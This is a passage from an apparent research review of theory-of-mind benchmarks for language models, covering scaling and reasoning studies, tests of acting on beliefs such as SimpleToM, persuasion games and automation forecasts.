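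The last test checked whether GPT-4o's explanations of behavior matched its predictions. Suppose Jason thinks a nearby box holds apples and a basket across the room holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. If GPT-4o infers that he likes both fruits, it should also predict that someone who likes both would walk to the basket. If it predicts the box instead, its inference doesn't account for what he did. A model with any consistent theory of mind should pass this test, even if its theory is quite unlike ours. GPT-4o fell well short in both settings.

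Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from a theory of mind. They tested only that model, in November 2024. People might not be fully consistent either, but the paper reports no human results. Waiting an hour and a half is also a greater burden than walking 50 steps, so some difference between the settings may be reasonable. The very low correlation for desires is harder to explain this way.

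### Reading high and low scores

Muchovej's test is close to what Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman called for in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). They argue that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because some use the phrase to mean giving the answers people give, while others use it to mean reaching those answers the way people do. A robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test, a standard check for self-recognition in animals, but nobody would conclude that it recognizes itself.

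One paper sorts misleading results into two groups. In the first, a model is right for the wrong reasons. It may predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens, or it may pass published test items because the company trained it on earlier failures, without having learned anything more general. In the second, a model is wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, because a question requires a long memory or knowledge of physics, or because its wording is misleading. One altered story introduces a false label with the words "yet, confusingly", which leads the reader to expect that someone will be fooled. The paper recommends stating these extra demands, adding controls for them, measuring people on the same items, and testing models that nobody can update without notice.

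PDDL-MIND and HOPTOM supply controls of this kind, which change what some of the earlier scores mean. GPT-4o nearly matches people on MuMA-ToM when given two translation steps and a short program, though plainly prompted models seemed years away from doing so. A low score on such a test is evidence of how a model performs alone on raw text, but weak evidence of what it could do as part of a larger system. Low scores on questions like HOPTOM's deserve more weight because the beliefs themselves are difficult, but only if the model had a chance to reason before answering.

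High scores call for similar caution. For example, o3's strong result on Hi-ToM is mainly evidence that it can combine one or two events, since most of the questions require no more than that. Hu, Sosa and Ullman add that the right standard depends on the purpose. To understand how a model works, researchers should remove every demand except the one they are studying. When testing a product that could harm its users, they may want to keep the extra demands, because real situations are complicated too.

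## Comparisons of model size and of reasoning

A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, in the text it learned from and in its later training, so comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 can't show which of these raised the scores. Several studies from 2026 come closer to varying one thing at a time. Some compare open models of different sizes from the same family, and others switch one model's reasoning on and off.

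### Tenfold increases in size

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Trott and colleagues studied 41 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, released between 2023 and early 2025. They reused the 192 passages from their earlier study of GPT-3 and again compared the probabilities each model gave to the object's old and new locations.

A model counted as sensitive to what the character knew if it leaned reliably more toward the old location when the character had missed the move. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) met this standard. The standard is weaker than answering correctly, since a model can lean more toward the old location and still favor the new one. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

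Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 8 points. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, has 13 billion parameters and scored 74.5%, 8.2 points below people. On this trend, a model with about 130 billion parameters would match people, but Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, and these scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. Size matters, but other differences between models can outweigh a fivefold increase in size.

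Instruction tuning had no clear effect, although it had raised the score of Google's PaLM by 25 points on nested beliefs. The test format may explain part of the difference. Base models learn to complete sentences, but the PaLM comparison used true-or-false questions, which they handle badly. When Trott and colleagues gave the tuned models questions instead of unfinished sentences, the models' average score rose only from 59.4% to 62%.

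None of this says much about the best models of 2026, which are far stronger and can reason before they answer.

### What larger models get wrong

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the same 192 passages and scored the false-belief passages separately from the true-belief controls. Larger models did better on the false-belief passages and worse on the controls. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four sizes of OLMo 2 near the end of their initial training. Half of the passages end with what the character "thinks" and half with where the character "goes to get" the object.

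| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 | 52 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 | 57 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 | 64 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 | 73 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 64 points on false beliefs and fell by 21 on true ones, for an overall gain of 21 points. Without true-belief controls, the gain would have looked three times as large.

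Some of the improvement is real. The smallest model chose the old location in 27% of false-belief passages and 24% of true-belief ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The largest chose it in 91% of false-belief passages and 45% of true-belief ones. Its answers depended much more on what the character had seen, but it was also more likely to name the old location in both kinds of passage.

The word "thinks" partly causes that habit. For one OLMo 2 model, Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated the average difference between its internal activity on passages ending in "thinks" and on matching passages ending in "goes to get". Adding this difference while the model read a "goes to get" passage made it more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, much as the word itself does. People show the same bias. In the data from Trott and colleagues, the effect of "thinks" on people was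 near the middle of the range for models, while what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model.

### When the ability appears in training

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points during training, which lets researchers hold size fixed and vary only how much text the model has processed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a standard grammar test after processing 0.05% of its training text, but needed 12.5% to score above chance on false-belief tasks. That is 250 times as much text, though the paper gives the ratio as about 25.

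Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text. Pythia stayed at chance at every size up to 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite 4 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one). Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in training. More parameters therefore seem to help only if the model also gets enough text, which may be why Trott and colleagues found no clear effect of the amount of text on its own. The two families also differ in other ways, so the comparison between them is less controlled than the comparison within each.

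The researchers also tested whether the 13-billion-parameter model could track the facts. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. As one would expect, the model learned to report where the wine started and ended before it learned to report David's beliefs about it. But it could not reliably identify who had put the wine in the garage. It also tended to complete "Marta thinks the wine is in the" with "garage", although Marta had moved the wine herself.

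Rivière and colleagues conclude that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of one general ability. That seems right for this model, whose success on false-belief tests didn't depend on a coherent account of who had done what.

### Nine models with and without reasoning

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on Hi-ToM and ToMBench, both mentioned earlier, and on ToMATO, which uses conversations between language models playing characters. In one conversation, Liam presses his friend Ethan, whose restaurant is losing money, to admit that something is wrong, and the question is how Liam feels as he does so.

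The table shows how many points higher or lower each reasoning model scored than its ordinary counterpart.

| Comparison | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on and off | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

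Only the two Qwen3 rows compare the same model with and without reasoning. In every comparison, the reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Their results on Hi-ToM were mixed.

DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on Hi-ToM entirely because of the harder questions. It beat V3 by 11 points on first-order questions but scored 19.6% on fourth-order ones, against 60.8% for V3. R1's wrong answers also tended to be long. Gong and colleagues call this "slow thinking collapse" and argue that long reasoning about other minds leads a model to abandon initial judgments that were correct. They also cite o3, which scored much lower on Hi-ToM at its highest effort setting than at its lowest.

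They also removed Hi-ToM's 15 answer options and had the models write their own answers. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They think that reasoning models given options tend to look for a justification for each one instead of working through the story.

### The limit on output

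A cap on response length may explain much of this. Gong and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens for models that allowed it. English text averages about four characters per token, so a response would reach the limit at about 8,200 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM peak between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If models reasoned worse the longer they went on, the errors would probably be spread over a wide range of lengths. A sharp peak near the limit is more consistent with responses being cut off before they reached an answer.

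The appendices list scores by order, types of error and response lengths, but not how many responses were unfinished. If unfinished responses counted as wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 was as accurate as DeepSeek-V3 when it finished a response, cutting off about a fifth of its responses would explain the whole 14.5-point gap.

One of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its Hi-ToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. They take this as evidence that shorter reasoning is better. But if the original responses could not exceed 2,048 tokens, the new limit removed at most about a quarter of the reasoning, which seems too little to produce a gain of 22.5 points. The gain could easily have come from ensuring that the model answered every question.

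The other Hi-ToM results are also consistent with truncation. A model that doesn't have to work through 15 options will probably write less and finish more often. OpenAI counts a model's hidden reasoning toward its output limit, so if the limit applied to o3, higher effort would have left more questions unanswered. The paper doesn't specify which models were exempt, so this explanation is likely but unproven. Rerunning Hi-ToM with a much higher limit would settle whether truncation was the cause.

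Several findings hold even if truncation was common. Truncation can only have lowered the reasoning models' scores, so their true lead on ToMBench is at least as large as measured. On ToMATO, stopping the reasoning early brought both Qwen3 models to within half a point of their scores without reasoning, so reasoning seems to have had little effect on their scores there.

Step-by-step prompts also still helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's score on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% and that of Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. The averages of these pairs, 69.4% and 58.6%, exactly match the two models' scores in the paper's main comparison. The "non-reasoning" scores on Hi-ToM therefore seem to include a step-by-step prompt on half of the questions, which makes reasoning look less useful than it was. Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode added 9 points to its "non-reasoning" score in the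 main comparison, but about 15 points to its score without the prompt.

### More effort from the same model

Other teams have varied how much a single model reasons, with very different results. In 2025, Kim and colleagues collected scores for two OpenAI models on the reworded version of ToMi, each at three effort settings. De Haan and colleagues reprint these scores.

| Model and effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
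|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

More reasoning effort improved o1's performance slightly. It raised o3-mini's score on false-belief questions by 37 points but lowered its score on true-belief questions by the same amount. The larger OLMo 2 models showed a similar trade-off, so both model size and reasoning effort can strengthen the tendency to give the answer expected in the classic false-belief test.

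*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that reasoning can change how a model interprets people. The study tested 40 open and seven closed models on everyday inferences, including the one from "some" to "not all" in the pizza story. Reasoning made 30 of the open models, and GPT-5, less likely to draw this kind of inference from "some", from "or", or from both. A few models, including DeepSeek-V4, became more likely to do so.

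The researchers also stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points. Compared with no reasoning, the model was 37 points more likely to infer "not all" after 128 tokens but 22 points less likely after 1,024. Truncation can't easily explain this, because the limit was 8,192 tokens and the scores excluded responses with no clear answer. The literal reading is logically valid but often not what the speaker meant. Reasoning did help the same model where meaning depended on context, adding 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 on one set of indirect answers. These inferences are related to theory of mind but don't require tracking anyone's beliefs through a story.

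Reasoning seems to help more on belief questions when there is more to keep track of. *OmniToM* (2026) asks models to extract the beliefs in a story and label them. On 21 stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 92.9% correctly with reasoning and 93.0% without, and GPT-5 scored 92.5% at medium reasoning effort and 92.0% at low. By contrast, reasoning tripled models' average score on HOPTOM's fourth-order questions, which depend on four separate events.

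### What reasoning adds

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) offers the best evidence on why reasoning helps. The models played a game that required them to decide whether a teammate needed information. Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. With reasoning, even some of the older models did well, and the best were close to perfect.

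Ackerman then replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and gave it to recent models with their reasoning off. Their average score on distinguishing a teammate's true beliefs from false ones rose from 64.3% to 97.4%. Reasoning models write out much the same information themselves, which is probably a large part of why reasoning helps them. When Ackerman kept the original stories and asked what a mistaken teammate believed, the models were right 99.7% of the time, still without reasoning. They could work out the belief when asked, but often failed to use it when choosing what to do.

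This fits the view of de Haan and colleagues that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find some of the time. They base that view partly on research in other fields, where reasoning training made models more likely to solve a problem on a given try, but the original models could solve the same problems with enough tries. They suggest running this test on theory-of-mind questions but have not done so. Their own comparison used Claude with reasoning switched off, which is not the same as a model that never had reasoning training.

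Kouwenhoven and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training. They included reasoning models but scored only the next word, so the models could not write out any reasoning first. Reasoning training raised overall accuracy but lowered it on true beliefs and on false-belief passages ending in "goes to get". In these models, at least, the training alone did not produce a more general understanding of beliefs.

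Gong and colleagues' headline result overstates their disagreement with this account. They too conclude that the models have the ability but lose marks because of how they reason. The two teams disagree about whether the way models currently reason usually helps. The strongest evidence that it hurts comes from long Hi-ToM questions, where the output limit would have lowered scores the most.

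## Tests that require acting on others' beliefs

Most of the tests so far end by asking what somebody thinks or where they will look, so the model can tell from the question that beliefs matter. In ordinary use it doesn't get that cue, and an assistant helping to plan a surprise party has to notice on its own that the guest of honor shouldn't get a copy of the invitation. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether models that can report others' beliefs also use them, either by asking the models to predict and judge behavior or by making them act. The results range from far below human performance to well above it, sometimes for the same model.

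### One story, three questions

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had language models generate two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that passed human checks. In one story, the chips in a can of Pringles are moldy. Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the cashier. Three questions follow each story.

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? She isn't, because nobody can see into a closed can.
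- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? She will pay.
- Mary pays for the chips. Was that reasonable? It was, given what she knew.

For the awareness question, the model has to report a mental state. For the behavior and judgment questions, it has to use that mental state without being prompted to think about it. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The top three models come from the original 2024 comparison, and the other two from a later version of the paper.

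| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15% on a two-option question is well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows about the chips. GPT-5 showed no such curse of knowledge when it estimated where Alice would look for her violin, yet it got 60% of the judgment questions here wrong. Unlike the Pringles story, the violin story closely resembles the classic false-belief task. Some of the errors may come from the word "reasonable", which can describe an outcome as well as a decision, but that ambiguity can't explain the mistakes about behavior.

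Newer models have not steadily improved. GPT-5 came out 11 months after o1-preview and scored about 20 points lower on both behavior and judgment.

The awareness scores are less impressive than they look, because the character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. People should answer nearly all the questions of all three kinds correctly, since three annotators had to approve every story. But discarding the stories the annotators disagreed about also made the set easier for people.

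Scores rose a lot when Gu and colleagues reminded each model of its own answer about awareness by including it in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96.9% on behavior and 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%, and needed a further prompt about mental states to get above 90% on both. Telling the models to think step by step helped much less. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox toward a community garden. GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control, without addressing whether the neighbor knew about the snake.

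*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to consider someone's mental state and then inferring it correctly. With the awareness question, the model doesn't have to take the first step on its own. The results with the reminders suggest that these models mostly failed to consider what Mary knew. This fits Ackerman's finding that models could identify a teammate's mistaken belief but often ignored it when choosing what to do.

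### Giving characters beliefs

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) introduced NCP-ExploreToM, a test adapted from the ExploreToM question set. The model has to move people and objects so that somebody like Sally ends up with a particular belief, rather than say where Sally will look.

A task might have three goals: Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and only then take the laptop to reception. Characters go wherever the model sends them, do nothing else, and believe only what they have witnessed. Some tasks involve second-order beliefs, and some require several beliefs to hold at the end.

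The team wrote 120 sets of goals and placed each in five settings, including a wedding reception and a military base. This made 600 tasks, 440 of which involve a false belief. Six models attempted every task. Forty adults recruited online did 15 tasks each, so each task was attempted by only one person. The table shows success rates in percent. The true-belief figures are calculated from the differences and variances that Slater and colleagues published.

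| | False-belief tasks | True-belief tasks | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| People | 54.8 | 89.4 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4 | 76.9 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6 | 69.4 | 43.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2 | 88.1 | 23.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0 | 85.6 | 22.8 |

GPT-5 was the only model that outscored people, and its whole lead came from the false-belief tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from people on the false-belief tasks but scored 25 points lower than they did on the true-belief tasks.

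People and models all did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues find this encouraging, because deception usually depends on false beliefs. But the gap was 35 points for people and only 8 for GPT-5, so it may not last as models improve.

Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief tasks also require theory of mind, because the model must make sure that each character sees the relevant event. The two Haiku models' results cast doubt on this. The models matched people at creating true beliefs but almost never managed to create false ones. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model must get someone out of it before creating a false belief, but it can often create a true one by moving things in full view, without considering who is watching.

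The human baseline is probably somewhat low. Participants had to pass two easy practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, which screened out anyone who couldn't work the interface. In an earlier pilot, participants used a text version like the models' and did unexpectedly badly, so the team replaced it with a picture of the rooms in which they could drag people and objects around. If the interface mattered that much, some of the remaining errors may also have had little to do with beliefs.

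People's success rate also varied less across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with nearly 5 for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.1. Slater and colleagues suggest that people may be using one general ability while models rely more on verbal associations. I think the data are too limited to support that. With only 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could have produced a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points for GPT-5, and people's 1 point is low enough that it may be partly luck.

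### Answering and acting on the same tasks

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions. They wrote a story in which the goals come true and asked the model about each belief and location in it. A model passed only if it answered every question about the story correctly. Comparing the two results shows whether a model that can answer the questions can also do the task. The table shows results for the 440 false-belief tasks, again in percent.

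| Model | Passed the questions | Succeeded at acting | Succeeded at acting after passing the questions | Succeeded at acting after failing the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 | 37.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 | 51.5 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 72.5 |

These four models rank in exactly the opposite order on questions and on action. The differences on questions are small, so the reversal may be a coincidence, but anyone choosing among them by question score would have picked the worst one at acting. Very low question scores are more informative, since the Haiku models passed 10% or less of the question sets and almost none of the false-belief tasks.

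Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 21 percentage points more likely to complete a task if it had passed the questions for that task, but GPT-5 was only 9 points more likely. GPT-5 completed 74 tasks whose questions it had failed. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that models could find tasks easier when they involve action because companies increasingly train models to act as agents.

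A second test that scores both abilities, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), at first appears to show a much larger gap. It puts teams of two to four AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table, and a teammate in another room has to confirm that the bowl is there, which it can do only after hearing about it. The team succeeds if everything is in the right state at the end. The agents then answer questions about what their teammates know.

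Juneja and colleagues emphasize that on their hard tasks, none of seven models succeeded in all three of its attempts, while the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. Because the 45% is an average over single attempts, the next table scores the tasks that way too. It leaves out three models with incomplete runs, because the researchers counted missing attempts as failures.

| Model | Standard tasks: acting | Standard tasks: questions | Hard tasks: acting | Hard tasks: questions |
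|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |

On the hard tasks, the four models average 5% for acting and 51% for the questions. On the standard tasks, the averages are nearly equal, at 28% for acting and 27% for the questions, and both Gemini models scored higher on acting than on the questions.

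The way the researchers made the hard tasks probably explains much of the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and current models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80% for the standard set. This favored tasks on which models act badly, whether or not they could answer the questions. New question sets also start out hard because the selection favors questions that current models fail.

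Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which table to use first messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to one it could. The researchers also checked that agents could complete each task when they shared all the private information. But a task like this requires both careful planning with very few messages and an understanding of what others know, and a failure could come from either. The main results don't include human scores, so they can't show how far the models are from people.

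### Games against an adaptive opponent

In a repeated game, a player who can predict the opponent wins more. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) tested language models (2,099 runs) and 251 people with two such games.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. The employer is a program that tracks the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices will affect what the employee expects. Each game lasts 150 rounds. The table shows the average payoff per round, first with an ordinary prompt and then when the model had to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

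| Player | Ordinary prompt | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek (non-reasoning version) | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people. The other models did much worse with the ordinary prompt, and only GPT-4.1 among them reached the human level by predicting first.

The extra prompt didn't necessarily help the models understand the employer. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. Their payoffs still rose by 7 to 8 points. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek had shirked in almost 99% of rounds, which is a poor strategy against an employer that learns. Asking for a prediction made it vary its choices, and this variation alone may account for most of its gain.

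Another reason the payoff is an imperfect measure of theory of mind is that a player can earn about as much as people do without representing the employer. Sohail and colleagues showed this by simulating a simple learner that favors whichever choice has paid off, with settings fitted to DeepSeek's choices. The pattern of choices is better evidence. A strategy of considering how one's own moves influence the opponent best fit the choices of both people and GPT-5, although GPT-5 switched between working and shirking more often than simulations of that strategy did.

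The other game was rock-paper-scissors, which only GPT-5 and DeepSeek played. Their opponents were programs that each reasoned at one of three fixed depths. The simplest didn't model the player, the next responded to what the player tended to do, and the deepest expected the player to be responding to it. The ideal player reasons exactly one level deeper than the opponent.

GPT-5 beat people against all three opponents. It also did better as the opponents reasoned more deeply, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek much worse. Sohail and colleagues estimated depth of reasoning from each player's choices and found that GPT-5 usually adjusted correctly to every opponent, whereas people did so reliably only against the simplest. Predicting first didn't raise DeepSeek's overall score.

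GPT-5 had some advantages. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds, but people had to remember them. People also had three seconds to choose, while the models had no time limit. GPT-5's lead shows that it can exploit an opponent's strategy given a record of recent play, but a person with the same record and more time might not lose.

### Persuading someone whose views are hidden

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can change somebody's mind. They call this ability planning theory of mind, which means working out what to say or do to give someone the beliefs that will lead to a desired action.

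In the game MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, but the target is missing four facts. In one example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target prefers C and dislikes fast AI development. The persuader can succeed by revealing that A would slow development and C would speed it up. Revealing everything fails because the target would then choose B. The target is a program that accepts whatever it is told and answers questions truthfully, but offers no information unless asked.

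When the target's knowledge and preferences were visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games and people won 22%. When this information was hidden, people won 29%. Moore and colleagues report that o1-preview's win rate was then 11 percentage points lower than people's, though another comparison in their paper implies a gap of about 19 points. Either way, o1-preview did not do significantly better than the 10% they set as chance.

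The main difference was in asking questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in roughly 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. The models' failure resembles the one in the Pringles story, in that they could use a mental state once they had it but often didn't ask about it.

The human scores are low enough to raise doubts about the baseline. Seeing the target's preferences should have helped people, but it didn't, and some of the 124 participants never won in up to five games. Many may not have understood that they needed to withhold some facts.

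A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the newer o3 and got the same result. o3 excelled when it could see the target's views and did no better than chance when they were hidden, while human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. The team then replaced the programmed target with people, who either played its role or acted on their own opinions. o3 was more persuasive with these targets than human persuaders were, significantly so when it could see information about the targets' views.

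People respond to confident, fluent arguments, while the program responds only to relevant facts. Persuading people is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, and a model that fails to persuade the program may still persuade people.

### Better test scores and real users

If question scores measured a skill that carries over to conversation, raising them should make a model more helpful. Gong, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026). They took four published methods that raise scores on story-based tests and adapted them for conversation. Two of the methods use special prompts and two use further training. The researchers applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and three to GPT-4o.

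None of the methods significantly improved the models' help with mathematics, physics, moral questions, coding or document editing, and one made Llama significantly worse at physics. In simulated counseling, the gains were statistically significant but small, with GPT-4o's best overall rating rising from 7.37 to 7.58. Further training lowered Llama's ratings for ethics.

One hundred people then chatted with several versions of one of the models about a problem such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and ranked the anonymous replies. They showed no significant preference for the improved versions.

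This is good evidence that a higher test score doesn't always benefit users, but weaker evidence that theory of mind doesn't matter in conversation. The methods may have taught the models to handle test stories without improving the underlying ability. Helping with a physics problem also depends mostly on knowing physics. And a small preference would be hard to detect when users differ so much in which replies they like.

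### How much later models caught up

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to match or beat adults on most of the published tests in the comparison by Strachan and colleagues. The table shows the number of months between GPT-4's release and that of each model in this section.

| Task | Result | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection game, predicting first | GPT-4.1 level with people | 25 |
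| Inspection game, ordinary prompt | GPT-5 level with people | 29 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | GPT-5 above people | 29 |
| Creating false beliefs | GPT-5 above people | 29 |
| Persuading a program with hidden views | o3 still at chance | More than 25 |
| Judging behavior in *SimpleToM* | GPT-5 at 40% | More than 29 |

On the tests where models have caught up with people, the delay was at most 25 to 29 months. It was probably shorter, because neither Slater's team nor Sohail's tested o1 or o3, which came out before GPT-5 and might also have matched people.

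The comparison also uses different tests, so part of the delay may reflect harder tasks. *SimpleToM* avoids this problem by asking all its questions about the same stories. GPT-4 already got 96.6% of the awareness questions right, yet 29 months later GPT-5 still got most of the judgment questions wrong. The best judgment score in Gu and colleagues' comparison is DeepSeek-R1's 65.8%. But GPT-5 is now 16 months old, and the reminders raised the scores of much weaker models by up to 59 points, so a current model might need to do little more than routinely check what each person knows.

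## Forecasts of social reasoning and how they have fared

Economists who studied automation in the 2010s generally expected social skills to be among the last that machines would acquire. People read one another largely by intuition and can't state the rules they use, so programmers can't write those rules into software. Language models got around this problem by learning from huge amounts of text, and by 2025 GPT-5 was outscoring adults at creating false beliefs and exploiting an opponent's strategy. A forecast can be judged against results like these only if it says what should happen, by when, and how to check it. Most forecasts of social reasoning leave out at least one of these.

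### Jobs that need social intelligence

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. *Technology Is Only Making Social Skills More Important* (Harvard Graduate School of Education, 2015) gives the period as the next two decades, which would run to about 2033. Frey and Osborne expected people to keep doing work that relies on social intelligence, as well as creative work and unstructured manual work.

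In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) explained that they had based their 2013 forecast that social tasks would be hard to automate on how bad chatbots were at the time. At a 2012 contest, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 29% of judges that it was human by posing as a boy from Odessa with poor language skills. The 2013 forecast did make some exceptions. Frey and Osborne rated telemarketers among the workers most at risk, and they thought a computer could in principle make subtle jokes if it had a large collection of human jokes and a way to rate its own attempts. They observed in 2023 that computers had both.

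In their 2023 paper, Frey and Osborne gave up much of their original claim. They now thought that "AI may be able to replace human labour in many virtual settings" and drew a general rule from this: "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated". They kept the claim for work done in person, since language models have no bodies, and for long-standing customer relationships, which they thought companies would not entrust to a model that regularly makes things up. They expected telemarketers, travel agents and call center operators to disappear, but gave no date.

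When the university announced the paper in September 2023, Frey stressed that key bottlenecks to automating social tasks persisted (*Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, 2023).

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast still has about seven years to run, but they withdrew it for remote work after ten years. The forecast is hard to call simply wrong, because it applied only "in the absence of major leaps", and large language models may well count as a major leap. That exception is so broad that almost no outcome could have refuted the forecast.

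The part they kept has little to do with theory of mind. Even if a model could work out exactly what a client believes and wants, it could still lack a body, and a company might not trust it with the account. Better scores on belief questions therefore can't refute this part. Employment figures for in-person and remote jobs could, although it would take some work to separate the effect of AI from other influences on employment.

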